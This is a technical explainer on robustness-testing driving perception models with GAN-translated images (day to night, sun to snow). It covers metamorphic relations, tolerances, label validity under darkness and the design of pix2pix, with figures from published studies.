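# Testing vision models with image translation: turning day into night and sun into snow

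## What translated test images are

A translated test image is a photograph that one neural network has redrawn in different light, weather or season for testing another network. Most of the work concerns driving, where cameras have to work at night and in rain, fog and snow, but developers have far more photographs taken on clear days than in any other condition. The translator is the network that redraws the photograph, the source image is the original photograph, and the target condition is what the translator imitates, such as night or snow.

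In *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Xu (2025) trained the small detector YOLOv5s on 40,000 street images, all taken in daytime. On real night photographs, it scored 31.8 out of 100 on mAP, the usual score for detection. The same model scored 45.5 when trained on 20,000 day and 20,000 night images. Leaving night images out of the training data lowered the score by almost 14 points, which a daytime test would not have revealed.

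Xu could measure the loss because the images came from BDD100K, a public American collection with many labelled night photographs. Suppose instead that a developer has the detector, 5,000 labelled daytime test images and only a few dozen labelled night ones. Each label is a class name and a rectangle, such as "car" from pixel column 410 to 530 and row 300 to 370. The translator turns each daytime image into a night version in which the car should still occupy the same rectangle. The old labels then fit the new images, and the developer has 5,000 labelled night images without paying anyone to draw rectangles. The drop in score from the day set to the night set estimates how much darkness degrades the detector's performance, but the estimate is good only if the translated images resemble real night photographs and still contain the labelled objects.

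Distribution shift occurs when the images a model receives in use come from a different population than the images it trained on. Xu separates three forms of it, writing x for the image and y for the correct answer. In covariate shift, the distribution of images P(x) changes while the relation P(y|x) stays the same. In label shift, the frequencies of the answers P(y) change, and in concept shift, the relation P(y|x) changes. Real night usually involves more than one of these shifts, since the images are darker and the traffic is different. A translated set changes only the appearance of the images, because each night image keeps the cars and pedestrians of its daytime source. This makes the comparison cleaner than one between unrelated day and night photographs, but also narrower, because it leaves out the differences between day and night traffic.

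### How a network redraws a photograph

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights, example by example, until the network's outputs come close to the known right answers. Given an image, a steering network outputs a steering angle and a translator outputs another image.

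The usual definition of image translation comes from *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (Isola, Zhu and colleagues, 2016), which describes it as translating one possible representation of a scene into another, given enough training data. Its examples include day to night. Scoring the output during training is hard because nobody can write down a formula for "looks like a photograph taken at night". A generative adversarial network, or GAN, uses a second network to do the scoring. The first network, the generator, makes images. The second, the discriminator, receives real and generated images and estimates how likely each is to be real. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to separate real images from generated ones and adjusting the generator so that its images receive higher estimates.

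An ordinary GAN starts from random numbers and produces any plausible night street, but testers need a specific street at night, with the same car in it. A conditional GAN therefore takes a given input, in this case the source image. In Isola and colleagues' design, the discriminator also receives the source image, so its estimate applies to the source and output images as a pair.

### Detection, segmentation and their scores

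The model under test is usually a detector, which draws a box around each object and names it, or a segmenter, which assigns a class such as road, sky or person to every pixel. The scores for both are based on intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the output and the label divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the label for a car is a box 100 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and the union is 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. The box counts as a hit at a threshold of 0.5 but as a miss at 0.75.

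A detector also attaches a confidence to each box. Lowering the minimum confidence for a box to count raises recall, the share of real objects found, and usually lowers precision, the share of reported objects that are real. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall for one class, and mAP is its mean over all classes. Xu used a single overlap threshold of 0.5. Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian (2026), in *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, also reported the stricter average over thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, which gives lower numbers for the same detector. mAP scores from different papers are therefore rarely comparable. The scores run from 0 to 1, though most authors multiply them by 100.

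For segmentation, the IoU of "road" is the number of pixels that both the output and the labels mark as road, divided by the number that either marks as road. mIoU is the mean over classes, so it can hide large differences between them. In *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) trained DeepLabv3+, a common segmenter, on real night photographs and tested it on others. It scored 59.2 mIoU, with 94.7 for road and 8.3 for trucks.

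### Weather, noise and attacks

Night, rain and snow are semantic variations, which are changes a person would describe in words. They alter nearly every pixel in an image of a street but leave the street itself the same. Pixel noise is random variation in pixel values, such as a camera sensor produces in poor light. An adversarial perturbation is a small change, often too faint for a person to notice, computed to cause an error in a particular network.

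*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) formalizes part of this distinction. For a classifier f and a collection C of corruptions c, chosen without regard to the network, corruption robustness is the average over C of P(f(c(x)) = y), the chance of a right answer on the corrupted image. Adversarial robustness is the minimum of P(f(x + δ) = y) over all changes δ smaller than some limit b, so it measures the worst case for that particular network. Turning day into night changes an image far more than any such limit allows, so a network that withstands every small δ may still fail on night images. Tests on translated images measure average-case robustness, as long as the tester does not select the images that cause the most errors.

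### Filters written by hand

Before testers used image translation, they programmed the changes themselves. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) built DeepTest, a tool that altered driving photographs in nine ways and checked whether a steering network still gave nearly the same angle. It brightened an image by adding a constant to every pixel and raised the contrast by multiplying every pixel by a constant. The fog and rain effects came from layered Photoshop filters. The tool also searched for combinations of changes that activated neurons earlier images had not, much as software testers look for inputs that run untested lines of code.

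DeepTest flagged an altered image when the squared steering error exceeded a set multiple of the network's average squared error on the original images. Three networks from a public competition produced 4,448 flagged cases in fog and 741 in rain when the multiple was five. One network, Rambo, accounted for 4,112 of the fog cases, and another, Chauffeur, accounted for 650 of the rain cases. Rambo's input is the difference between successive video frames, so a fog layer that shifted from frame to frame would disturb that input in a way real fog might not. The counts alone don't show whether the weakness is to fog or to the filter. Tian and colleagues conceded that their pictures might not be exactly reproducible in reality because of the position of the sun and the angle and size of the raindrops.

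Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark, Common Corruptions, made such filters a standard. It has 15 types, including noise, blur, snow, frost, fog and brightness, each at five strengths. Other researchers added fog or rain layers to Cityscapes, a set of clear-weather photographs from German cities. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) lists two of the resulting datasets, Foggy Cityscapes and RainCityscapes.

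A simple filter cannot reliably turn day into night, because the right change to a pixel depends on what the pixel shows. At noon a pale sky and a white van may have the same pixel value, but after dark the sky is black while the van under a street lamp is still pale. A filter that uses only pixel values would have to change both in the same way, and subtracting a constant would darken lamps and headlights that should be lit. Snow poses the same problem because it covers the road, the kerb and the tops of branches but leaves the walls of houses almost bare. *DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) used a GAN for this reason. The scores of real segmenters also vary by region. Sakaridis and colleagues found that buildings, vegetation, signs and sky were harder to segment at night than in other conditions, whereas road and pavement were hardest to segment in snow, probably because snow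 cover makes them look alike.

Later filters treat regions of an image separately. *When Color-Space Decoupling Meets Diffusion for Adverse-Weather Image Restoration* (2025) criticises earlier datasets for not showing how weather lowers contrast and changes the background tone. The paper builds its own driving dataset by using segmentation to find the sky, replacing it with grey, and simulating puddles with reflections. Each effect needs its own rule, and the dataset's seven conditions, which range from dense fog to glare, don't include night or snow.

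A filter can be useful even if it looks unconvincing. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) found that segmentation models' scores under the snow filter correlated closely with their scores in real snow (0.87). The brightness filter was a poor substitute for night, with a correlation of 0.27.

### Real photographs for comparison

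Checking whether a translated test set gives accurate results requires real photographs of the target condition, and most of these come from two public collections. *BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) contains 100,000 forty-second videos from drivers in New York, the San Francisco Bay Area and elsewhere in the United States, about half recorded at night. Annotators drew boxes around ten kinds of object in one frame of each video.

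Yu and colleagues also ran an early version of the experiment in Xu's paper. A detector trained on 30,000 daytime images scored 30.6 on daytime photographs and 23.6 on non-daytime ones. When it was trained on 30,000 non-daytime images instead, its score on non-daytime photographs rose only to 25.3. Most of the seven-point drop therefore remained, because pictures taken in poor light are harder even for a detector that has trained on them. Xu's detector, a different model measured with a looser score, recovered far more from night training. A lower score on night images, real or translated, does not by itself show that more night training would raise it.

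BDD100K has much less data for segmentation. Sakaridis and colleagues checked its 10,000 pixel-labelled images by hand and found 345 taken at night and 23 in fog, with labels they judged unreliable. Their own collection, ACDC, has 1,006 night images and 1,000 each of fog, rain and snow, all from Switzerland. They drove every route again by day in clear weather and used satellite positioning to match each image to a clear photograph from roughly the same spot. Labelling took 3.3 hours per image, or about 13,200 hours for the whole set. They withhold the labels of the 2,000 test images for a public benchmark, so outside testers have labels for 506 night images.

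The segmentation model HRNet, trained on Cityscapes, scores 80.4 mIoU on that dataset but 20.6 on ACDC's night images and 35.1 on its snow images. Part of the drop may come from differences in country and camera between the two datasets, which a translated copy of Cityscapes would hold constant. ACDC also came without bounding boxes for traffic lights and signs, so *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) had to derive them from the pixel labels.

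Newer models have reduced the problem but not removed it. Gohari and colleagues tested three detectors on 750 hand-labelled photographs covering 25 combinations of route, weather and light. All three did worst on unlit highways, where YOLOv8 scored 12.9 against an overall mean of 34.2, Co-DETR 25.6 against 53.2, and SAM3 26.8 against 56.1. Each combination had only 30 photographs, so the individual scores are rough, but the pattern holds for all three models.

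An alternative to translation is to label real night photographs automatically, since they are easy to take but laborious to label by hand. In the same study, Gohari and colleagues had SAM3, a large general-purpose vision model, label the rest of their recordings. YOLOv8's score rose from 34.2 to 50.2 after training on those labels. The method is less suitable for test sets because SAM3's labels are least reliable on dark roads, where testers most need them. Gohari and colleagues kept their hand-made labels for the final test.

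### Scene preservation and realism

A translated image must preserve the scene and look realistic. The objects, their positions and the road layout must stay the same, or the old labels will be wrong. The image must also match real photographs of the target condition. Otherwise, the score measures the model's response to the translator's style.

A translated image can look realistic without preserving the input scene, and the reverse can also happen. When Isola and colleagues withheld the input from the discriminator, training rewarded only realistic output, and the generator produced nearly the same picture whatever the input. When they removed the discriminator and rewarded only closeness to the correct picture, the images kept the layout but were blurred. Xu's translated night streets kept their vehicles and road markings, but at least one had a patch of green noise in the sky.

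The two demands can also conflict outright, because real darkness hides things. A daytime source image might clearly show a pedestrian in a dark coat, sixty metres away on an unlit road. In a faithful night version, the pedestrian would be invisible but still labelled, so the detector would lose points for missing someone the image does not show. If the translator keeps the pedestrian visible, the label stays correct, but the test is easier than detecting the same pedestrian on a real road at night.

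Sakaridis and colleagues had the same problem with real photographs. Their annotators first labelled only what they could make out in the night or snow image, then used the clear daytime photograph and the original video to label the rest. Every ACDC image comes with a mask of the regions whose labels changed between the two passes, so testers can treat unclear areas separately. Translated images have no such mask unless the tester makes one.

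## Deciding what may change and what answer is correct

Before translating any images, a tester has to write down which condition they will imitate, how severe it will be, and which of the model's outputs should stay the same. A tester who decides this after seeing the results can excuse almost any failure, for instance by saying that a missed pedestrian was too dark to count as an error.

### Which night, and how dark

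The condition comes from the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the developers intend a system to work. This domain usually covers road types, geographic area, speed range, weather and time of day, according to Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*. Safety standards and a UN regulation on automated lane keeping require tests to cover it extensively. However, in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 31 studies and listed poor coverage of specific domains among the field's persistent gaps.

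The tester can also use the domain to decide what to leave out. A delivery van that never leaves a lit city centre doesn't need a test on dark motorways, and heavy snow matters little to a fleet in the tropics. "Night" alone is too vague, because a street lit by lamps and a country road lit by headlights are different tests. If a hand-written filter makes the change, the tester can give severity as a number, using the filter's strength setting. A translator without such a setting imitates the photographs it trained on, so the specification has to describe those photographs instead.

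### The metamorphic relation

Software testers call whatever supplies the right answer an oracle. Often there is none, or it is impractical to use. Metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed in 1998, instead checks whether a program's answers to two related inputs follow a known rule. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 0.7 still knows that sin(−0.7) = −sin(0.7), and can run the program on both numbers and compare the results.

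Zhang and colleagues write the general form as p(f_I(i)) = f_O(p(i)) for every input i. Here p is the program, f_I is the change to the input, and f_O is the change that should follow in the output. In the sine example, both functions reverse the sign. For a translated image, f_I is the translator, written τ. If the model under test is a steering network, f_O leaves the output alone, because the road bends the same way in snow as in sunshine. Substituting both into the general form gives

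DNN(τ(i)) = DNN(i),

where DNN, for deep neural network, is the model under test. The formula contains no label. A tester can therefore apply it to any amount of unlabelled video, and *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) puts the potential at millions of test cases from a single relation.

Exact equality is too strict in practice. Any change to the image will move the steering angle by some fraction of a degree, and a car can tolerate that. Zhang and colleagues therefore accept a difference up to an error bound ε:

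|DNN(i) − DNN(τ(i))| ≤ ε.

If the network steers 4 degrees on the source image and 9.5 degrees on the snowy version, the difference is 5.5 degrees. This difference violates the relation at ε = 5 but satisfies it at ε = 10.

### Choosing the tolerance

If ε is small, the test flags harmless wobbles, and if it is large, the test misses dangerous errors. For the steering network Chauffeur in translated snow, Zhang and colleagues counted 4,839 violations with a bound of 10 degrees and 653 with a bound of 40. The lower count may leave out serious errors. Tian and colleagues give the maximum steering angle of the car in the same public driving challenge as 25 degrees either way. On that scale, a bound of 40 degrees would pass a network that steered 19 degrees left on the source image and 19 degrees right on the translated one.

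In Tian and colleagues' own test, the multiple of the average squared error sets the tolerance, as ε does, but it limits the distance from the human label rather than from the network's earlier output. Raising the multiple from 1 to 10 cut the flagged rain images from 6,133 to 63, but the flagged fog images only from 9,018 to 2,801. Most of the rain errors were therefore modest, while many of the fog errors were large. Readers can see this difference only if the tester reports counts at several tolerances.

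A strongly rotated image may call for a different steering angle than the original. For simple changes such as rotation, Tian and colleagues therefore kept only the settings at which the network's average error stayed close to its error on the original images. This filter removes cases where the correct angle has changed, but it also removes any change that consistently causes large errors, which is what a robustness test should find. They did not apply the filter to fog or rain.

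A detector outputs a set of boxes, so the tester has to define when two sets count as equal. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019) needed such a criterion to check whether adding one object to a picture disturbed the detections of the others. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025), which concerns vehicles that pool their sensor data, rejects exact equality because boxes drift slightly between runs and would cause many false alarms. *SETA* (2026) gives a looser example for synthetic fog, in which the detector must keep a subset of its original detections and add no spurious ones, since fog can hide objects. The tester therefore has to set both the overlap at which two boxes count as the same and the share of boxes that may disappear.

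### Consistent but wrong

A model can satisfy the relation with two similar answers that are both wrong, as *MarMot* (2023) states. For example, a detector passes if it misses a pedestrian both by day and at night, but fails if it misses the pedestrian by day and finds them at night, even though its night output is correct.

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) measured how often this happens in language models. The model's answer to the original input was wrong in about 37% of the test groups. The metamorphic check flagged a fault in 10% of all groups and missed the error in the other 27%, probably because a model that misreads the original tends to misread the altered version in the same way. In another 11% of groups, the check found a fault although the original answer was right. Rates for vision models may differ, but the mechanism is the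 same.

A developer who has labels for the source images should therefore use them, and use the relation only for unlabelled video. Using the labels requires each daytime label to be correct for the translated image too.

### When the daytime label stops being valid

Whether a label is still correct after translation depends on what the network is meant to output as well as on the image. Suppose the translator covers a road in fresh snow that hides lane markings. For a network that finds lane markings, the old label is now wrong, and the tester should delete the hidden lines from it or have someone redraw the visible ones. The label for a steering network can stay the same, since a driver would infer the lane from the kerbs and the tracks of other cars and follow much the same path. If only traces of the markings remain and annotators disagree about them, the tester can exclude that part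 of the image.

A slippery road can change the correct driving action even when everything in the picture is visible. Zhang and colleagues assumed that steering should stay approximately the same in rain and snow. Baresi and colleagues disagreed about snow, because lower friction might require a different steering angle on the same road, and they filtered out every condition that would change the correct driving action. Their final list has 52 conditions, from fog to "Tokyo", and its weather conditions include neither rain nor snow. The list does include "winter", however, and a picture of winter may well contain snow. Testers who exclude a condition should check that the translator doesn't add it when producing a different one.

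A tester can change the expected answer instead of excluding such conditions. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) includes the relations that a car should slow down when day turns to night or sun to rain. The equation then becomes an inequality, speed(τ(i)) < speed(i). In *AutoMT*, Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025) used language models to derive such relations from German and Californian traffic rules. Three experts checked whether the relations matched their rules, and over 93% of their ratings for each region were positive.

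The verdicts were less reliable. Liang and colleagues showed 15 licensed drivers 118 pairs of original and altered scenes, along with what the driving network did, and asked whether its behaviour was reasonable. The drivers' judgement matched the relation's verdict in 66.2% of cases. In one disputed case, the network kept its speed after the tool added snow. This violated the relation, but the drivers thought the road safe enough for a steady speed. Drivers should generally slow down in snow, but that rule is a poor oracle for a light dusting on a straight road. A relation of this type therefore needs to specify the severity of the conditions and the car's starting speed, since a car that is already moving very slowly has no reason to slow further.

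A pedestrian hidden by darkness is the hardest case. Keeping the label penalizes the detector for missing someone who isn't visible in the image, but deleting it treats an occupied road as empty. *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (2020) offers a compromise for real night photographs. Its annotators use daytime images to help mark the unreadable regions, much as ACDC's do, and its score includes those regions but treats them differently from the rest.

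### Asking whether a person could still see it

Someone has to decide which objects are hidden. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) turns that judgment into a measurement. Its principle is that if a change to an image doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the model's either.

Hu and colleagues first made a scale for how much an image had changed, based on visual information fidelity (VIF), a standard estimate of perceived image quality that equals 1 for an undamaged picture. Visual change is 1 − VIF, or 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture. About 2,000 participants then saw original and altered photographs for a fifth of a second each and chose between "car" and "not car". There were eight simple types of alteration, including frost, blur and noise. The researchers sorted the images by visual change and looked for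 the point at which people's performance fell significantly. For frost, accuracy did not fall significantly until visual change passed 0.84, and people's answers stayed consistent with their answers on the originals up to 0.91.

Each limit defines a requirement. Correctness-preservation uses labels and requires the model to be at least as accurate on altered images within the limit as on the originals. Prediction-preservation needs no labels and is a metamorphic relation with a built-in tolerance. Hu and colleagues measured how often the model's answer stayed the same under the slightest alterations, and required it to stay the same at least as often across the whole range that people tolerate. This baseline accounts for the model's ordinary instability, so the tester doesn't have to guess an ε.

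None of the 13 tested image classifiers met the requirements with 95% confidence. The shortfalls were often tiny, but the rule allows no drop at all. ResNet50, a widely used classifier, failed on frost with an accuracy of 99.1%, compared with 99.6% on the original images. The two requirements can also rank models differently. For JPEG compression, one of seven models ranked second on correctness but last on consistency, so a tester who measures only one may choose the wrong model.

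The numerical limits don't carry over to translated images. The scale suits changes that weaken the picture or add noise, but a translator can also blacken the sky and light the street lamps. Even for frost, the accuracy limit fell from 0.84 to 0.61 when Hu and colleagues switched to a collection of smaller, blurrier photographs. A tester can still reuse the procedure by showing people the translated images and recording what they find. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026), evaluators could answer "unsure", and the share of unsure answers is a separate score, because images that puzzle people may not be valid tests.

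### Reaching a verdict without labels

In *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth*, Attaoui and Pastore (2025) had no labels to start from. They tested a segmenter that marks rock, sand and soil in images of Mars, as part of a project with the European Space Agency. A simulator rendered the terrain, a GAN made the result look like a photograph, and a search algorithm varied the rover's position and orientation to find images that the segmenter handled badly. Space simulators often cannot output the correct segmentation, so the search needed another way to detect failures.

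They compared four measures. The first flips the image left to right, segments both versions, flips one result back and computes the mIoU between them. A low value means at least one of the two outputs is wrong. The second does the same with random noise in place of the flip. The third measures how far the network's internal activity is from anything it produced on its training images. The fourth runs the network five times with random neurons switched off and measures how much the output varies.

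To test whether these signs pointed to real errors, Attaoui and Pastore used a purpose-built simulator that output the correct answers, which they hid from the search. The images found by flipping had a median true mIoU of 0.44. The median was 0.48 for noise, 0.50 for unusual activity, 0.63 for switched-off neurons and 0.64 for randomly generated images. A search guided by the correct answers reached 0.50, so flipping did at least as well as using labels. However, the segmenter's median on real Mars photographs was also 0.44, so the images found by flipping were harder than typical generated images but no harder than typical real ones.

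The method produces a list of suspicious images rather than a pass or fail result. Attaoui and Pastore suggest grouping similar images and having engineers label a few from each group by hand. They first had to retrain the segmenter on flipped images, because otherwise a mismatch might only have meant that it hadn't seen flipped images before. They left out weather changes, which may not apply on Mars, but the flip check would work on a street image translated to night. If the detector finds a pedestrian in the night image but not in its mirror image, that points to an error at night, even if the daytime label is no longer valid. The check can't reveal a pedestrian that the detector misses in both images.

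### A specification for a pedestrian detector at night

The following specification is for an imaginary delivery van with 5,000 labelled daytime photographs from its own camera.

| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Operational design domain | City streets, up to 50 km/h, day and night, dry roads |
| Target condition | Clear, dry night at two severities: street lamps on, and headlights only |
| Outside the test | Rain, snow, fog, motorways |
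| May change | Sky, brightness, colour, camera noise, lamps, headlights, reflections |
| Must stay the same | Number, position and size of people; vehicles; road layout |
| Relation | Every pedestrian box found by day has a night box with an IoU of at least 0.5, and no new boxes appear |
| Tolerance | The detector may lose 5% of the pedestrians it found by day |
| Label rule | Five people search the night image without seeing the source. If four or five find the pedestrian, keep the label; if none or one does, count the pedestrian as hidden; otherwise exclude |
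| Pass mark | Night recall on the kept labels is at most 5 points below day recall |

The tester sets the tolerance with a trial run, following Hu and colleagues. The tester darkens the source images very slightly, finds that the detector loses 2% of its boxes, and allows a slightly larger loss. The viewers must not see the source image, because anyone who knows where the pedestrian stands will think they see the pedestrian in a black patch. Some of the images should contain no pedestrian, to catch viewers who guess.

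Suppose the headlights-only images contain 1,000 labelled pedestrians. The viewers find 850, miss 100 and disagree about 50. Of the 850, the detector finds 765 by day (90%) and 680 at night (80%), so it fails the pass mark. Comparing the boxes shows that it found 660 pedestrians both times, 105 only by day, 20 only at night and 65 never. It therefore lost 105 of 765 at night, or 14%, which is also over the tolerance. But the relation also flags the 20 correct night-only detections as errors and does not flag the 65 pedestrians missed both times. Both mistakes can be identified only by checking the labels.

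The label rule matters as much as the tolerance. Suppose the detector found 80 of the 100 hidden pedestrians by day and none at night. If the tester had kept their labels, recall would have dropped from 89% to 72%, a fall of 17 points instead of 10. The extra 7 points would have come from people whom the viewers could not see either. The 100 hidden pedestrians still belong in the test report as a separate figure. More training will not enable the detector to find them in these images, so the van needs brighter headlights, a lower speed or a sensor that works in the dark.

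## Training a translator on matched pairs of photographs

The van's specification requires a night version of each daytime photograph, with the street and the people in it unchanged. One way to build a translator is to photograph the same places by day and by night and train a network to turn each day picture into its night counterpart. Isola and colleagues introduced pix2pix, a network for this task, in 2016. Newer work often uses diffusion models, which form an image by removing noise step by step. *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) compares three translators built on them. Pix2pix is simpler, so a tester can more easily trace a fault in a night image to a particular choice in training.

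### Two losses added together

A loss is a number that training tries to reduce. Each training example for pix2pix consists of a source image x and a real photograph y of the same scene in the target condition. The generator G turns x into G(x). The discriminator D receives x together with either y or G(x) and estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely the second image is to be the real one. The adversarial loss is

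L_cGAN(G, D) = E[log D(x, y)] + E[log(1 − D(x, G(x)))],

where E is the average over the training examples. The sum reaches its maximum, zero, when D gives 1 to every real pair and 0 to every generated pair. Training adjusts D to raise the sum and G to lower it, so this loss penalises the generator for any image that the discriminator can recognise as generated.

The L1 loss compares the output with the real night photograph of that street:

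L_L1(G) = E[‖y − G(x)‖₁].

In practice, this is the average absolute difference between corresponding pixel values. It penalises every pixel that is too bright, too dark or the wrong colour, whether or not the picture as a whole looks real. The full objective adds the two losses:

G* = arg min_G max_D L_cGAN(G, D) + λ L_L1(G), with λ = 100.

Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1 and a generated night image differs from the real photograph by 0.05 on average. The L1 part then adds 100 × 0.05 = 5 to the loss. The generator trains on the adversarial loss in the form −log D(x, G(x)), which adds 0.69 when the discriminator's estimate is 0.5 and 2.3 when it is 0.1. An output that differs greatly from the real photograph therefore adds more to the loss than one that only looks artificial.

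Training alternates between the two networks. The generator makes a night image, and the discriminator's weights move one step towards an output, D, of 1 for the real pair and 0 for the generated one. Isola and colleagues halve the discriminator's loss so that the discriminator doesn't learn too fast. The generator's weights then move one step towards a higher D for the generated pair and a smaller L1 loss, while the discriminator stays fixed. The generator minimises −log D because log(1 − D) hardly changes when D is near 0, as it is at first if the early images are poor. After training, the tester needs only the generator.

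The L1 loss isn't enough on its own because a daytime photograph doesn't fully determine how the scene looks at night. When several values are possible for a pixel, the L1 loss is smallest at their median. If similar shop windows are lit in 40% of the night photographs, the generator minimizes this loss by making them dark every time. Headlights fall on different pixels in each photograph, so the median at almost every road pixel is unlit asphalt. A generator trained only on L1 would therefore tend to leave the headlights out. The adversarial loss counteracts this because generated night streets without bright lights are easy to distinguish from real photographs.

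### Tying the output to the source image

If the discriminator doesn't see the source image, the generator can return the same street for every input. Isola and colleagues measured the effect on Cityscapes, where the generator received a label map, an image giving the class of every pixel, and had to generate the matching photograph. A segmenter trained on real photographs then labelled the generated images, and the score was the share of pixels whose label matched the map. The unconditioned GAN scored 0.22 and the conditional GAN 0.57. Adding an L1 loss to the conditional GAN raised its score to 0.66, compared with 0.80 for real photographs.

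However, an unconditioned GAN with the L1 loss scored 0.64 in the same experiment. Once L1 compares each output with its own target, showing the source image to the discriminator adds very little. The discriminator may not even learn to check that the two images match. In *Are conditional GANs explicitly conditional?*, Boulahbal, Voicila and Comport (2021) froze a generator, trained its discriminator to convergence, and then gave the discriminator real Cityscapes photographs with the wrong label maps. It still classified the mismatched pairs as real. They therefore question whether the match between input and output in networks such as pix2pix comes from the adversarial part at all. They propose shuffling the training pairs and teaching the discriminator to reject the mismatches.

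Others stopped giving the discriminator the source image. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Multimodal Image-to-Image Translation*, found that this gave better results. Xia, Monica and colleagues (2022), in *Image-to-Image Translation for Autonomous Driving from Coarsely-Aligned Image Pairs*, compared the two approaches on well-aligned pairs using Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far apart two sets of images are in the features of an image classifier (lower is better). When pix2pix drew aerial photographs from maps, its FID was 111.1 with a discriminator that received the map and 91.4 with one that did not. The second discriminator also received real photographs of other places for comparison.

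Some part of training has to link each output to its source image, but it doesn't have to be the discriminator. A tester therefore can't infer much about how well a translator preserves the scene from the fact that it is a conditional GAN.

### Edges that cross over, and a judge of small patches

Pix2pix's generator shrinks the image through a series of layers into a compact summary and then expands it. The summary can represent a street with trees on the left but is too small to record the exact line of every kerb. The generator is therefore a U-Net, whose skip connections copy the output of each shrinking layer to the expanding layer of the same size, so edges can bypass the summary. In another Cityscapes comparison, with a larger batch size, the generator scored 0.55 with skip connections and 0.29 without them.

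Skip connections help keep a car inside its labelled bounding box, but they also make it easy for the network to copy edges that should disappear at night, such as the border of a shadow cast by the sun or the outline of a pedestrian in a dark coat.

For a 256×256 image, the discriminator, called a PatchGAN, gives a 30×30 grid of estimates, each based on a patch of 70×70 pixels, and averages them. Isola and colleagues left the broad layout to the L1 loss and used the discriminator for fine texture. Training with 70×70 patches gave a score of 0.66 on Cityscapes, compared with 0.39 for single pixels and 0.42 for a discriminator that covered the full image. A small discriminator also has fewer weights to train and works on images of any size.

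Because the discriminator judges each 70×70 patch separately, it can miss inconsistent lighting in night images. Suppose a street lamp is at row 40 of the image and the pavement beneath it is at row 190. No patch contains both. A lit lamp and dark pavement are each realistic within their own patches, so the discriminator has no basis for penalising a bright lamp that lights nothing. The L1 loss compares each place with the real photograph separately and has no term for whether the two agree. The generator can still learn the connection, since its summary covers the whole image, but the adversarial loss doesn't require it to. The same problem affects headlights and their reflections, and people whom a detector can find only because a lamp shines on them.

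Larger images make the gap wider. A 70-pixel patch spans more than a quarter of the width of a 256-pixel image but only a twenty-ninth of a Cityscapes photograph, which is 2,048 pixels wide. Zhu and colleagues added a second discriminator with 140×140 patches. The later pix2pixHD uses generators and discriminators at several scales, according to *A review of Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs) and its applications* (2021). If the image is shrunk to a quarter of its width, a 70-pixel patch covers 280 pixels of the original, so the lamp and the pavement are more likely to fall in the same patch. The loss still doesn't represent how light travels. A renderer like the one used in *ISETHDR* (2024) calculates the light from the sky, headlights and street lamps separately.

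### One night for each street

The same daytime photograph of a street could match many night photographs, with different lamps lit, different exposures and a wet or dry road. Isola and colleagues first gave the generator random numbers as an extra input, so that each draw might produce a different night image, but the generator learned to ignore them. The researchers then switched off random neurons instead, both during training and when using the finished network, but the output still varied little.

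The L1 loss helps explain why random input barely changes pix2pix's output. Each source image has one target photograph in the training set, and the random numbers carry no information about it, so any variation they caused would move some outputs further from the target. Zhu and colleagues measured this variation by generating many satellite photographs from each map and computing the average distance between them in a classifier's features. The distance was 0.013 for pix2pix with random input, compared with 0.262 for random pairs of real satellite photographs.

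Their own network, BicycleGAN, replaces the random input with a style code, a vector of eight numbers that selects one appearance. During training, an encoder network computes a code from the real target photograph, and the generator has to rebuild that photograph from the source image and the code. The generator learns to use the code because it contains information that helps with this task. Training also includes the reverse task, in which the generator receives a random code and the encoder has to recover it from the generated image. This discourages the generator from producing the same picture for different codes. BicycleGAN's outputs were 0.110 apart, and people mistook them for real photographs 34% of the time, compared with 28% for pix2pix. Zhu and colleagues also used BicycleGAN to turn night into day, rather than day into night, but did not measure the variety of those results.

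A translator that produces one output per scene tests each street on only one version of night. Suppose a detector would find a certain pedestrian on seven nights out of ten. The tester sees a single hit or miss and can't tell whether it was typical. Translating more streets averages out some of this chance variation, but not a feature that all the images share, such as lamps that are always lit. The van's specification also has two severities, with and without street lamps, so plain pix2pix needs two sets of pairs and two translators.

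### Webcams and repeated drives

Pix2pix learned to turn day into night from webcam photographs, which show the same view at all hours. The images came from *Transient Attributes for High-Level Understanding and Editing of Outdoor Scenes*, for which Laffont, Ren and colleagues collected 8,571 photographs from 101 fixed webcams over several months. Isola and colleagues trained on 17,823 images from 91 of those webcams. This is more than the whole collection contains, probably because one photograph can appear in several pairs.

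Buildings and kerbs line up almost perfectly in such pairs, but the translator is trained on only 91 places. None of the cameras moves along a road behind its own headlights, so a photograph from the van would be unlike anything in the training set. The exposures are also months apart, so if many of the day pictures come from summer and the night ones from winter, the translator learns to treat bare trees as part of night.

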